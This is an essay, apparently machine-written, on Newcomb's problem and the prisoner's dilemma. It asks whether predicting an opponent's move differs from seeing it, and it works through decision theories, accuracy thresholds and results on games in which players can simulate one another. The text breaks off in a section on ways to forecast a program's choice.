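# Prediction, simulation and secrecy in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

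## The two problems and the question that joins them

Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are standard puzzles in the theory of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor forecasts whether a person will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly, and then the person chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect before learning the other's move. If one of the players is a predictor, it is unclear whether the moves are still secret, because the predictor may know the other player's move without having seen it.

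A short exchange on the forum LessWrong raised the difficulty in August 2009. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) outlined a new theory of rational choice, and readers tried it out in the comments. Wei Dai (2009) described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma among computer programs, some of which receive another player's source code before they move. One such program works out what each kind of opponent would do if the program cooperated and if it defected, and then cooperates. A commenter posting as RickJS quoted this reasoning and said it seemed to "violate the secrecy assumptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma problem". He had thought that each prisoner must commit to an action before learning what the other did, and he asked what he was missing.

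On 28 August RickJS followed up with a longer comment that borrowed its categories from board war games. In some games, both sides commit in secret and their moves take effect together. In others, one side commits first, but the moves still take effect together. In chess, the first move takes effect before the opponent moves. RickJS thought the prisoner's dilemma was a game of secret commitment, and he suspected that the thread had turned it into a game where one prisoner commits first and the other finds out. He also remarked that a selfish player does better by defecting even with leaked information. That is true of the player who receives the leak, but not necessarily of the player whose move leaks, because the other side can now base its move on what it learned.

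But the programs in Dai's game read each other's code and reason about what it will do, without seeing any moves. The objection succeeds only if this amounts to learning the other player's action.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb stated the problem in 1960 but never published it, as Wolpert and Benford recount in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). Benford, who wrote papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken one box. Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

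You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all of this except what it forecast.

| Your choice | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
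|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. One option dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the other player has done, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. The argument for one-boxing is that, if the predictor is good, most people who take one box leave with a million dollars and most who take both leave with a thousand. Nozick observed that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Philosophers still disagree. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

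A predictor is a player or device that forecasts what you will do and fixes its move on that basis before you make yours. Many online discussions call it Omega. It cannot see the future. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires it to be part of the physical world and to work from an examination of you and perhaps from your history. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the forecast could be made at the same time as your choice, or even afterwards, without changing the problem, so long as your choice had no effect on the forecast. Filling the box in advance is a convenient way to guarantee this.

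The predictor's accuracy, written r, is the probability that its forecast is right given the choice you actually make. Neal assumes for simplicity that r is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Conditioning on the choice matters because a predictor can have a high overall rate of correct forecasts and still be useless. If 95 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts two boxes, it is right 95% of the time but wrong about everyone who takes one box, so taking one box never wins the million.

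Neal adds that nothing you know about yourself should change your estimate of r. You might know that you hated your decision theory course, or notice an early leaning towards one box. In a proper Newcomb problem, such private facts don't change the predictor's chance of being right about you, given what you finally do.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each leniency for testifying against the other. Staying silent is cooperation with the other prisoner, and testifying is defection. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, T is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator, R is what each gets when both cooperate, P is what each gets when both defect, and S is what a player gets for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, so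 only the order of the payoffs matters. The running example takes its values, 6, 5, 1 and 0, from Dai's comment. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| Your move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 6 instead of 5. If the other player defects, it gets you 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore dominates cooperation for both players, since the game is symmetrical. But if both follow dominance, they get 1 each, when they could have got 5 each by cooperating.

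Secrecy matters less to this argument than RickJS's question suggests. If you could see the other prisoner's move, you would still do better by defecting. The argument fails if the other prisoner's move responds to yours, because you would then be choosing between columns as well as within one.

A matching predictor is a player that cooperates if it predicts that you will cooperate and defects if it predicts that you will defect. It cannot see your move, and its own move is already fixed when you make yours. But if it is highly accurate, the two of you will rarely make different moves.

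The payoffs of Newcomb's problem have the same order. If one-boxing counts as cooperation, T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0. Lewis called the two problems one and the same. They differ at least in that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stake in the result, so each cell of the payoff table has one number instead of the two in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Three theories of rational choice

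Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If you think the million is there with probability q, taking the opaque box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't affect the comparison. A CDT agent takes both boxes and, by the same reasoning, defects against a matching predictor, since defecting adds 1 whichever move was forecast. Lewis accepted this verdict however reliable the forecast might be.

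Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the best expected outcome given that you perform it. Your choice therefore counts as evidence about what is in the box. If r is 0.9, a person who takes one box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. A person who takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. Critics reply that this confuses causing a good result with merely having evidence of one. Their favourite example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not reduce anyone's risk of cancer.

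Functional decision theory (FDT) grew out of the timeless decision theory (TDT) that Yudkowsky outlined in 2009. An FDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure, the rule or program that turns what it knows into a choice, wherever that procedure is computed. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second displays, although no signal has passed between them, because both carry out the same calculation. If the predictor reached its forecast by working through the agent's decision procedure, the agent's choice and the forecast are related in the same way. An FDT agent therefore takes one box, as the Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* explains, so that its procedure outputs "one box" in both places.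 In the smoking lesion problem, only the agent computes its procedure, so it smokes. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, claims the same advantage for TDT in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where it leads to mutual cooperation. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, also presents TDT as a remedy for systematic failures of EDT and CDT.

The case for FDT rests heavily on the claim that rational agents should end up with the money, which many philosophers do not accept. In his critical review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz recalls the standard view that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. On that view, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 chose rationally when the opaque box was already empty, and the predictor rewarded one-boxers for choosing irrationally.

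Gary Drescher made a more technical complaint in the 2009 thread. He said we need a reason to think that the forecast would have been different if you had chosen differently, and he suspected that Yudkowsky's formalism assumed this link instead of deriving it. He thought the problem would get worse when the two computations were only roughly alike. Identical calculators are an easy case, but a predictor that goes by your height and head size, which are among the measurements Neal allows, computes nothing that resembles your decision procedure. Such a predictor may still do better than chance, and an EDT agent would take its record seriously, but it gives much less support to the FDT argument for taking one box.

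### The accuracy at which cooperation pays

EDT favours cooperation with a matching predictor only if the predictor is accurate enough. If the forecast were a coin toss, your choice would give you no evidence about the other side's move, and defection would be better on all three theories. We can calculate how accurate the predictor must be.

Suppose you cooperate. With probability r the predictor has forecast this correctly and cooperates too, so you get R. With probability 1 − r it has forecast defection and defects, so you get S. The expected payoff given cooperation is

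rR + (1 − r)S.

Suppose instead that you defect. With probability r the predictor saw it coming and you get P, and with probability 1 − r it was wrong and you get T. The expected payoff given defection is

rP + (1 − r)T.

Cooperation has the higher value when the first expression exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in r gives r[(T − S) + (R − P)] > T − S, and therefore

r > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

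For the running payoffs T − S is 6 and R − P is 4, so the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6.

| Accuracy r | Expected payoff if you cooperate | Expected payoff if you defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

For Newcomb's problem, T − S is $1,001,000 and R − P is $999,000, so the threshold is 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 0.5005. Lewis got the same figure by dividing the thousand by the million, which gives 0.001, then adding one and halving the result. (He called this ratio r, which differs from the r used here.) His method also works for the running payoffs. Defecting adds 1 in either column, and the other side's cooperation is worth 5 to you in either row, so the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2, and the threshold is (1 + 0.2)/2, which is again 0.6.

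Lewis's version also covers a predictor that is better at spotting one kind of choice than the other. He averaged the chance of a correct forecast given that you take the thousand and the chance given that you decline it. A predictor that is right about 80% of cooperators and 50% of defectors averages 0.65, which is enough for an EDT agent to cooperate at the running payoffs. The plain average suffices only because T − R equals P − S. If defecting gains different amounts against a cooperator and against a defector, the two accuracies carry different weights.

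In every prisoner's dilemma, T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half, and an EDT agent will not cooperate if the predictor is no better than chance. Because R is larger than P, the threshold is also always below one. An EDT agent would therefore cooperate if the predictor were accurate enough, even if imperfect, however strong the temptation to defect.

The difference between the two figures matters in practice. At an accuracy of 0.55, an EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects in the running dilemma, where cooperating is worth 2.75 and defecting 3.25. The prize in the opaque box is so large that, by EDT's calculation, taking one box has the higher expected value even when the predictor is weak. The payoffs in an ordinary dilemma are seldom so unequal. CDT has no such threshold, so a CDT agent defects even at an accuracy of 1.

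### What the forecast does to the game

The calculation holds r fixed while you decide what to do, and Wolpert and Benford think the whole paradox comes from this step. You and the predictor can divide control over your choice and the forecast in two ways. In the first, the predictor sets how its forecast depends on your choice, you set how likely you are to make each choice, and one-boxing is best. In the second, the predictor sets how likely each forecast is, you choose independently of the forecast, and two-boxing is best. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two descriptions conflict. For example, if you take both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast was, the forecasts cannot always match your choices. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify which game you are playing, and that the apparent contradiction disappears once it does.

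Neal objects that the second description leaves out the predictor's skill, the one thing that makes the problem interesting. He seems to be right. A forecast can correlate with a choice that did not cause it, and a CDT agent can accept that the predictor is excellent and still take both boxes.

Wolpert and Benford make a smaller point that bears directly on RickJS's question. They note that writing the one-boxer's reasoning as an ordinary game would take two stages, in which you move first and the predictor moves after seeing your choice. Newcomb's problem rules that out because the predictor acts first. Still, whether you face a perfectly accurate predictor that matches your move or an opponent who watches you move and then copies you, you get 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

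Does predicting a choice differ from seeing it if the payoffs are the same? The answer may depend on how the predictor works, and in particular on whether it has to simulate the agent by running the agent's decision procedure, or a close copy of it, step by step. A predictor with only partial information about the agent might do far less than that, which raises the question of how much information must leak before its accuracy passes 0.6. It is also an open question whether two people are still playing a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs remain 6, 5, 1 and 0 but one player's move depends on a forecast of the other's.

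## The difference between predicting a choice and seeing it

An observer's move depends on what you do, while a predictor's move depends on evidence from before you did it. Suppose you had changed your mind at the last moment, with everything before that moment left as it was. If the other player's move could have changed as a result, that player saw your move; otherwise, they at most predicted it.

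### Three games with the same payoffs

We can draw the running dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, as a tree in which each fork is a decision. Two forks that a player can't tell apart form a single information set, and the player has to make the same move at both.

When both players move in secret, the tree can start with your fork. The other player has one fork after you cooperate and another after you defect, but both belong to the same information set, so the other player must make the same move at both. We could equally well draw the other player's fork first.

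If the other player moves second and sees your move, the game tree has the same shape, but the other player knows whether you cooperated or defected and can respond differently to each. That gives it four strategies instead of two: always cooperate, always defect, copy your move, or do the opposite.

If the other player is a predictor that moves first, its fork is at the top of the game tree, and your two forks form one information set because you don't know its move. This is the same tree we would draw for secret moves if we put the predictor first, and nothing in it represents the forecast. To represent it, we would have to add an earlier event, such as whatever gave you your present character, that influences both your choice and the evidence the predictor examines.

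| Game | What the other player's move depends on | Could a last-moment change by you alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret moves | Its own reasoning | No |
| Second mover who observes | Your act | Yes |
| Predictor who moves first | Evidence about you from before the act | No |

A predictor doesn't quite fit RickJS's distinction between committing in secret and committing first, because it does both. A prisoner who finds out what the other has committed to learns about an existing commitment, but a predictor moves before you have committed to anything.

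Predicting a choice can be hard to distinguish from seeing it if the predictor examines the person very late. Neal requires that the person have ample time to deliberate after the boxes are filled, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the forecast. He rejects Slezak's proposal to use brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of it. Using such recordings resembles seeing the choice, since they detect a decision already under way. Spohn holds that people have in effect decided before the forecast, even if they have never considered the question. If he is right, there is no last-moment change, and every good predictor is detecting a decision already made. Neal replies that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different one.

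### Does perfect prediction amount to seeing?

One can argue that perfect prediction removes the secrecy of the prisoner's dilemma. A perfect matching predictor's move always agrees with yours, just as the move of an observer who copied you would. Anyone whose move always agrees with yours has your move as information, so a perfect predictor has it too.

If r is 1, the first premise is true of every choice that people actually make. But an observer would match whatever you chose, which a perfect record of predictions doesn't guarantee. If your hand slipped and you pressed the wrong button, the observer would copy the slip, but a predictor that had studied only your reasoning would not have foreseen it. A truly perfect predictor would foresee slips too, but we still couldn't infer from its error-free record what would have happened if you had chosen differently.

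Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, trace the dispute over Newcomb's problem to the difference between predicting a choice and seeing it. Two-boxers hold the forecast fixed, so they think a correct forecast would have been wrong if they had chosen differently. One-boxers think the predictor would have anticipated the different choice. Fourny and colleagues call this relation between choice and forecast "counterfactual dependence". They distinguish it from causal dependence, since the choice isn't supposed to change the past, and they regard both the one-boxers' and the two-boxers' assumptions as rational.

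The last-moment test holds the past fixed by definition, so under it the predictor's move would have been the same whatever you chose, as two-boxers claim. But the predictor's move would have been different if you had been the kind of person who chooses differently. An observer's move would have been different in both cases. This is a real difference between the predictor and the observer, even if their moves agree with yours equally often.

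In a game that Fourny and colleagues use as an example, Peter has to predict Mary's choice, while Mary sees his before she chooses. Peter moves first. If he deviates, both get 0. If he cooperates, Mary can either cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or deviate, which gives her 2 and Peter −1. On the standard analysis, Mary would deviate, so Peter deviates and both get 0. Now suppose Mary believes that if she were to deviate, Peter would have anticipated it and deviated himself. She then cooperates, and both get 1. But by the time she chooses, she has already seen Peter cooperate. She has to treat his move as though it depended on a choice she is still making, which is hard to do when deviating would give her 2.

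The second premise depends on what it means to have your move as information. A third party who opened a perfect predictor's file before you chose would learn what you were going to do. In that sense the predictor has the information, much as a forecaster who was never wrong would know about tomorrow's rain. But the match between the prediction and your move doesn't show that the information came from the move. Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus always agree, although neither has access to the other.

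The secrecy RickJS had in mind therefore has two parts: the other prisoner doesn't know your move, and their move doesn't respond to yours. A perfect predictor does know your move, but its own move still doesn't respond to yours, which is all the dominance argument for defecting requires. So RickJS could fairly say that a program that works out its opponent's action has learned something that is secret in the usual story.

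Defenders of cooperation reply that the forecast depends on your decision procedure, not on the act. People usually change their minds for reasons, and a predictor that worked through your procedure would have worked through those reasons too. On this view, the last-moment test is unfair unless the change comes from outside the procedure, as a slip of the hand does. This is a good reply for predictors that follow your reasoning, but not for those that go by height and head size. In making it, defenders also concede that predicting differs from seeing, since an observer responds to the act whatever caused it.

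Predicting a choice also differs from seeing it if the procedure includes a coin toss. Someone who knew the procedure perfectly would know the odds of each act but not which one was coming.

### Transparent boxes and announced forecasts

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so you see the predictor's move before you make your own. Brilliant's *Newcomb's Paradox* gives two ways to reason about it. One is that you should obviously take both boxes, because you can see whether the million dollars is there. The other is that the predictor leaves the million-dollar box empty for people who would take both, so committing to take only that box puts you among the people who find the money in it.

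Once you have seen the million, EDT no longer recommends one-boxing, because taking one box isn't evidence of anything further about the contents and taking both gets you $1,001,000. Any argument for leaving the thousand has to be based on what kind of agent you would have wanted to be when the predictor made its forecast.

Transparent boxes also create a problem for the predictor. Because the contents reveal the forecast, an agent can decide in advance how to respond to each one, giving four possible plans.

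| Plan | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | One box | One box | One-boxing |
| Always take both | Both boxes | Both boxes | Two-boxing |
| Go along with the forecast | One box | Both boxes | Either |
| Falsify the forecast | Both boxes | One box | Neither |

Every predictor gets the last agent wrong. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes only the empty box. More computing power would not help, because no correct forecast exists. The plan costs the agent $1,000 whenever the box is empty, but it is easy to program.

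A forecast that stays true after the agent learns it is called a fixpoint. Fourny and colleagues define their solution as a fixpoint, an outcome that each player knows in advance and still acts to bring about. They prove that every finite game has exactly one such outcome if the players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two results. The proof assumes that players maximise their payoffs, which the falsifying agent does not do.

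An observer doesn't face this problem, because once you have acted, you can't make a true report of your action false. A predictor has to keep its own move secret to be perfect against every agent. So in a dilemma between a prisoner and a predictor, secrecy protects the predictor as well as the prisoner.

### What a selfish player gains by knowing

The worry about leaked moves assumes that a player can profit from them. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give a formula for how much the knowledge is worth. Suppose the other player makes move b with probability p(b), and your payoff is u(a, b) if you reply with a. If you learn b, you can choose the best reply to each move. If you don't, you have to choose one reply to the whole mixture. The value of the information is the difference:

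Σ p(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ p(b) · u(a, b),

where the sums run over the other player's moves and each maximum is over your own.

In the running dilemma, let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. A player who sees the other's move defects whichever move it is, and gets 6q + (1 − q) on average. A player who doesn't see it also defects and gets the same average, so seeing the move gives no advantage, whatever q is.

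Knowing the other player's move is useless to a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma, but in rock-paper-scissors it is worth as much as it could be. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose your opponent plays each move a third of the time. Without information, you average 0 whatever you do. If your opponent's move leaks to you each time, you win every round, so the information is worth 1 point per round.

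A selfish player who sees or predicts your move will therefore defect against you. You benefit from being predictable only if the other player's move depends on yours, as a matching predictor's does. Your payoffs in the running dilemma are then as follows.

| The other player | If you cooperate | If you defect |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish observer | 0 | 1 |
| Selfish perfect predictor | 0 | 1 |
| Copying observer | 5 | 1 |
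| Perfect matching predictor | 5 | 1 |

The columns depend only on whether the other player is selfish, not on whether it sees or predicts the choice. Each time a matching predictor cooperates with a cooperator, it gives up the extra 1 it would get by defecting. A story that includes such a predictor should explain why it behaves this way.

Dai saw that better prediction could destroy cooperation. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he imagined two similar agents who play the prisoner's dilemma one after the other. As long as each is uncertain what the other will do, their similarity gives them a reason to cooperate. But if the second agent has enough computing power to simulate the first completely, it knows the first agent's move. Their similarity then gives it no reason to cooperate, so it should defect. The first agent expects this and defects too. Dai had no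 answer and counted the case among his unsolved problems.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem could also have interests of its own. EPFL's *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved! Paper to appear in Theory and Decision* describes Weber's treatment, in which the predictor chooses strategically what to put in the box. If you have almost no faith in its ability, below 0.1% in the example, it does best to leave the opaque box empty, since you will take both boxes anyway. You then leave with $1,000. You do better when your faith in the predictor is high.

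### Who gains from moving second

If a predictor knows your move, you might say that you have in effect moved first, regardless of who acted first in time. Dai proposed in the same thread that if A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, then B moves first in the logical order. B can treat A's decision as depending on his own, while A has to take B's decision as given.

Yudkowsky answered that moving second in this sense always seemed to be a disadvantage, and asked for counterexamples. He illustrated the disadvantage with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window first, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Another commenter gave warfare as a counterexample, since it helps to know the enemy's plans, and Dai added rock-paper-scissors.

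RickJS had the opposite intuition and challenged anyone to describe a game in which one side commits first, the moves take effect together, and the side that knows about the commitment is worse off. Kovařík and colleagues have since described one, which they call the commitment game. You are the player who might see the other's move, and your payoff is listed first.

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
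|---|---|---|
| You play up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| You play down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If you can't see the other player's move, they choose left, which pays them more whichever row you choose. You choose down and get 2, and they get 1. If you can see their move, they can choose right, confident that you will see this and reply with up. You then get 1 and they get 2. So you do better when you can't see the move, provided the other player knows you can't.

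### Paying to simulate an opponent

In practice, finding out what someone will do takes effort. Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and so learn its move. They have AI agents in mind, because anyone who has a program's source code can run it in advance.

Their main example concerns Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble, which offers an AI assistant to manage them. If Alice trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble takes $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium and Alice walks out. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone.)

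Now suppose Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in isolation and report what it will do. If she does, she trusts the assistant when it will cooperate and otherwise walks out. She would still like to save the $7,000 by trusting blindly, but if she did, Bobble would want to defect. So in the cooperative equilibrium, both players randomise.

We can find the probabilities by making each player indifferent. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, blind trust gives Alice

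25(1 − d) − 100d,

while simulating gives her

25(1 − d) − 7.

These are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 7/100. Bobble gains $25,000 by cooperating, whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly. Bobble gains $150,000 by defecting if she trusts blindly, and nothing if she simulates. Bobble is indifferent when Alice trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she simulates with probability 5/6. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

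The cost of simulation doesn't appear in Bobble's condition, so Alice doesn't simulate more often when it gets cheaper. She still simulates five times in six, but Bobble defects less often. If simulation costs c thousand dollars, Bobble defects with probability c/100 and Alice gains 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars, so her profit disappears once the cost reaches $20,000. The old equilibrium, in which she walks out without looking, also remains possible, so simulation allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

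Alice predicts the assistant's action, because she learns what it will do before it does it. But the player with something at stake is Bobble, which wrote the assistant's instructions before she ran the simulation. If Bobble had changed them at the last moment, her report would have changed too, so by the last-moment test she sees Bobble's choice. The formal results are consistent with this. If someone paid Alice to simulate, the game would become one in which Bobble commits first and Alice observes the commitment. If simulation were too expensive, she would never use it, and the players would be back in the original game.

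Alice also needs no special policy to be a conditional player, because her selfish best reply is to trust if she learns that her opponent will cooperate and to walk out if she learns that he will defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is to defect in both cases. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, which excludes predictors that match the choice they predict. Under that assumption, paying to simulate an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma would be a waste of money.

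The effects of simulation vary widely across other games. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In games where cooperation requires the simulated player to keep its move private, simulation can hurt both players.

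### Opponents who randomise

Alice's programmer reports the assistant's actual move. If the assistant tosses a coin that the programmer can't predict, the programmer can report only the odds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases. In rock-paper-scissors against a robot that randomises evenly, Alice wins every round if she can foresee the robot's random numbers. Learning only its strategy doesn't help her, because all it tells her is that each move has a probability of one third.

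The loss is more surprising in a trust game. In their version, Alice and Bob get 20 each if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulation costs 2. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating. He can keep lowering the rate in this way. Once Alice has simulated, she can't get the 2 back, so she trusts any robot whose cooperation rate p satisfies

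20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0,

which means p ≥ 5/6, or about 83%. But at that rate trusting is worth nothing to her on average, so she can't recover the cost of simulating. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to submit a cooperative robot, and she walks out.

A third option for Alice restores cooperation. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially. She and Bob then get 10 each if it cooperates, while she loses 25 and he gains 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell whether she trusts it fully or partially. Full trust is now at least as good for her as partial trust only if 20p − 100(1 − p) is at least 10p − 25(1 − p), so p, the robot's probability of cooperating, has to be at least 75/85, or about 88%. Bob won't make the robot less reliable than that, because it would then get only partial trust, which pays him less. At 88%, Alice makes a profit. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob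 sometimes submits a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes trusts partially without simulating, but both still gain if simulation costs little enough.

This clarifies the reply that a forecast depends on the procedure and not on the act. Someone who knows your procedure but can't predict your coin tosses is in a weaker position than someone who sees what you do, and in the plain trust game, knowing only the procedure doesn't help at all. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never helps in games where the robot sees Alice's move before acting.

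### Noisy observation

Even an observer can misread a move. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even slight noise in what the second player sees. An example in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) shows why. A leader chooses S or C. A follower receives a signal of that choice, then also chooses S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

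| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader. If the signal is perfect, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome. If neither could see the other's move, both would play C and the leader would get 3.20.

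Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time and the follower is certain that the leader plays S. The follower then treats a signal of C as an error and plays S regardless. But then the leader does better with C, which yields 6.40, so the follower's certainty was mistaken. If the follower is instead certain that the leader plays C, the follower plays C whatever the signal, and the leader's best reply is C. This is the only remaining equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

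Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding randomised strategies. With those included, the game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the game above with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to be wrong as right, so the follower is indifferent between S and C when it sees one. It plays S about 49% of the time after a signal of C and always after a signal of S.

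Huck and Müller tested the two predictions with economics students in Berlin. In each version, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, with a new opponent each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who played S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Inexperienced players facing 10% noise behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted, but experience moved them towards the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured.

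Later theory is divided in the same way. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that in nearly all games, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives a little noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of looking has the same effect as no observation. This isn't true of every game, since a cooperative equilibrium survives in Alice's game when looking costs $7,000. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) describes contests in which the second player can buy a more precise signal and the leader's advantage survives in full.

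A predictor's forecast that is right 99% of the time resembles a signal with 1% noise. A strategic player who is already sure of your move may ignore that signal, but a matching predictor by definition acts on its forecast. The usual stories therefore depend more on the matching policy than they appear to.

### How people choose when they cannot see

Knowing an opponent's move can change what people choose. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had people play the prisoner's dilemma under three conditions: knowing that the opponent had competed, knowing that the opponent had cooperated, and not knowing. Many of them competed when they knew the opponent's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

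This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if you prefer an option when you know an event has happened, and also when you know it hasn't, you should prefer it when you don't know. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir suggest that people have a different reason for the choice in each case. When they don't know which case they are in, neither reason is clearly available, and they are reluctant to think through both.

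Shafir and Tversky explained Newcomb's problem in a similar way. In their task, a fictitious computer program served as the predictor, and 65% of 40 participants took only one box. On their account, someone who would take both boxes whether they saw the million or an empty box should also take both without looking, and one-boxers have failed to work through these two cases.

But an EDT agent who had worked through both would behave the same way, because the choice is evidence about the box's contents only while the box is closed. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs, someone who thinks the other player has a probability above 0.6 of choosing as they do has an EDT reason to cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice and to defect when they do. We can't tell from the choices alone whether people reasoned like this or avoided the problem.

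Neal cites the work as a warning that uncertainty itself may make people more likely to take one box, and he describes concrete methods of prediction partly to reduce that effect. The 65% is also hard to interpret under his conditions for a proper Newcomb problem, which require participants to be confident enough of the set-up and the predictor's accuracy to ignore the possibility of a mistake. Anyone who doubted that the program existed, or suspected that the contents of the box could still change, was solving a different problem.

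## Whether predicting an agent means simulating it

A predictor can know what an agent will do without simulating it. It may be able to prove the answer from the agent's code, look it up, or go by what similar agents have done. In a passage that Neal quotes, Lewis treated simulation as the model case of prediction. To predict whether he would take his thousand, you would make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and watch what it did. Simulation may be the only good way to predict some agents, but for others it wastes a great deal of effort.

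### Four ways to forecast a choice

Suppose a short program plays the running dilemma. It starts with the number 7. It then squares the number, adds 1 and keeps the last four digits, and does this a million times in all. After that it cooperates, whatever the number is.

A predictor could run the program. After about a million steps, it would find that the final number is 1205 and that the program cooperates.

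It could also read the code and prove what the program will do. The loop makes a fixed number of passes and has no other exit, so the program reaches its last line, which is an instruction to cooperate and doesn't use the number. The proof takes only a few steps and gives as much certainty as running the program, though it doesn't reveal the 1205.

If someone has already run the program and recorded the result, the predictor can look it up in a table. The prediction still depends on that earlier run, though, and the table is useless for a program that isn't in it.

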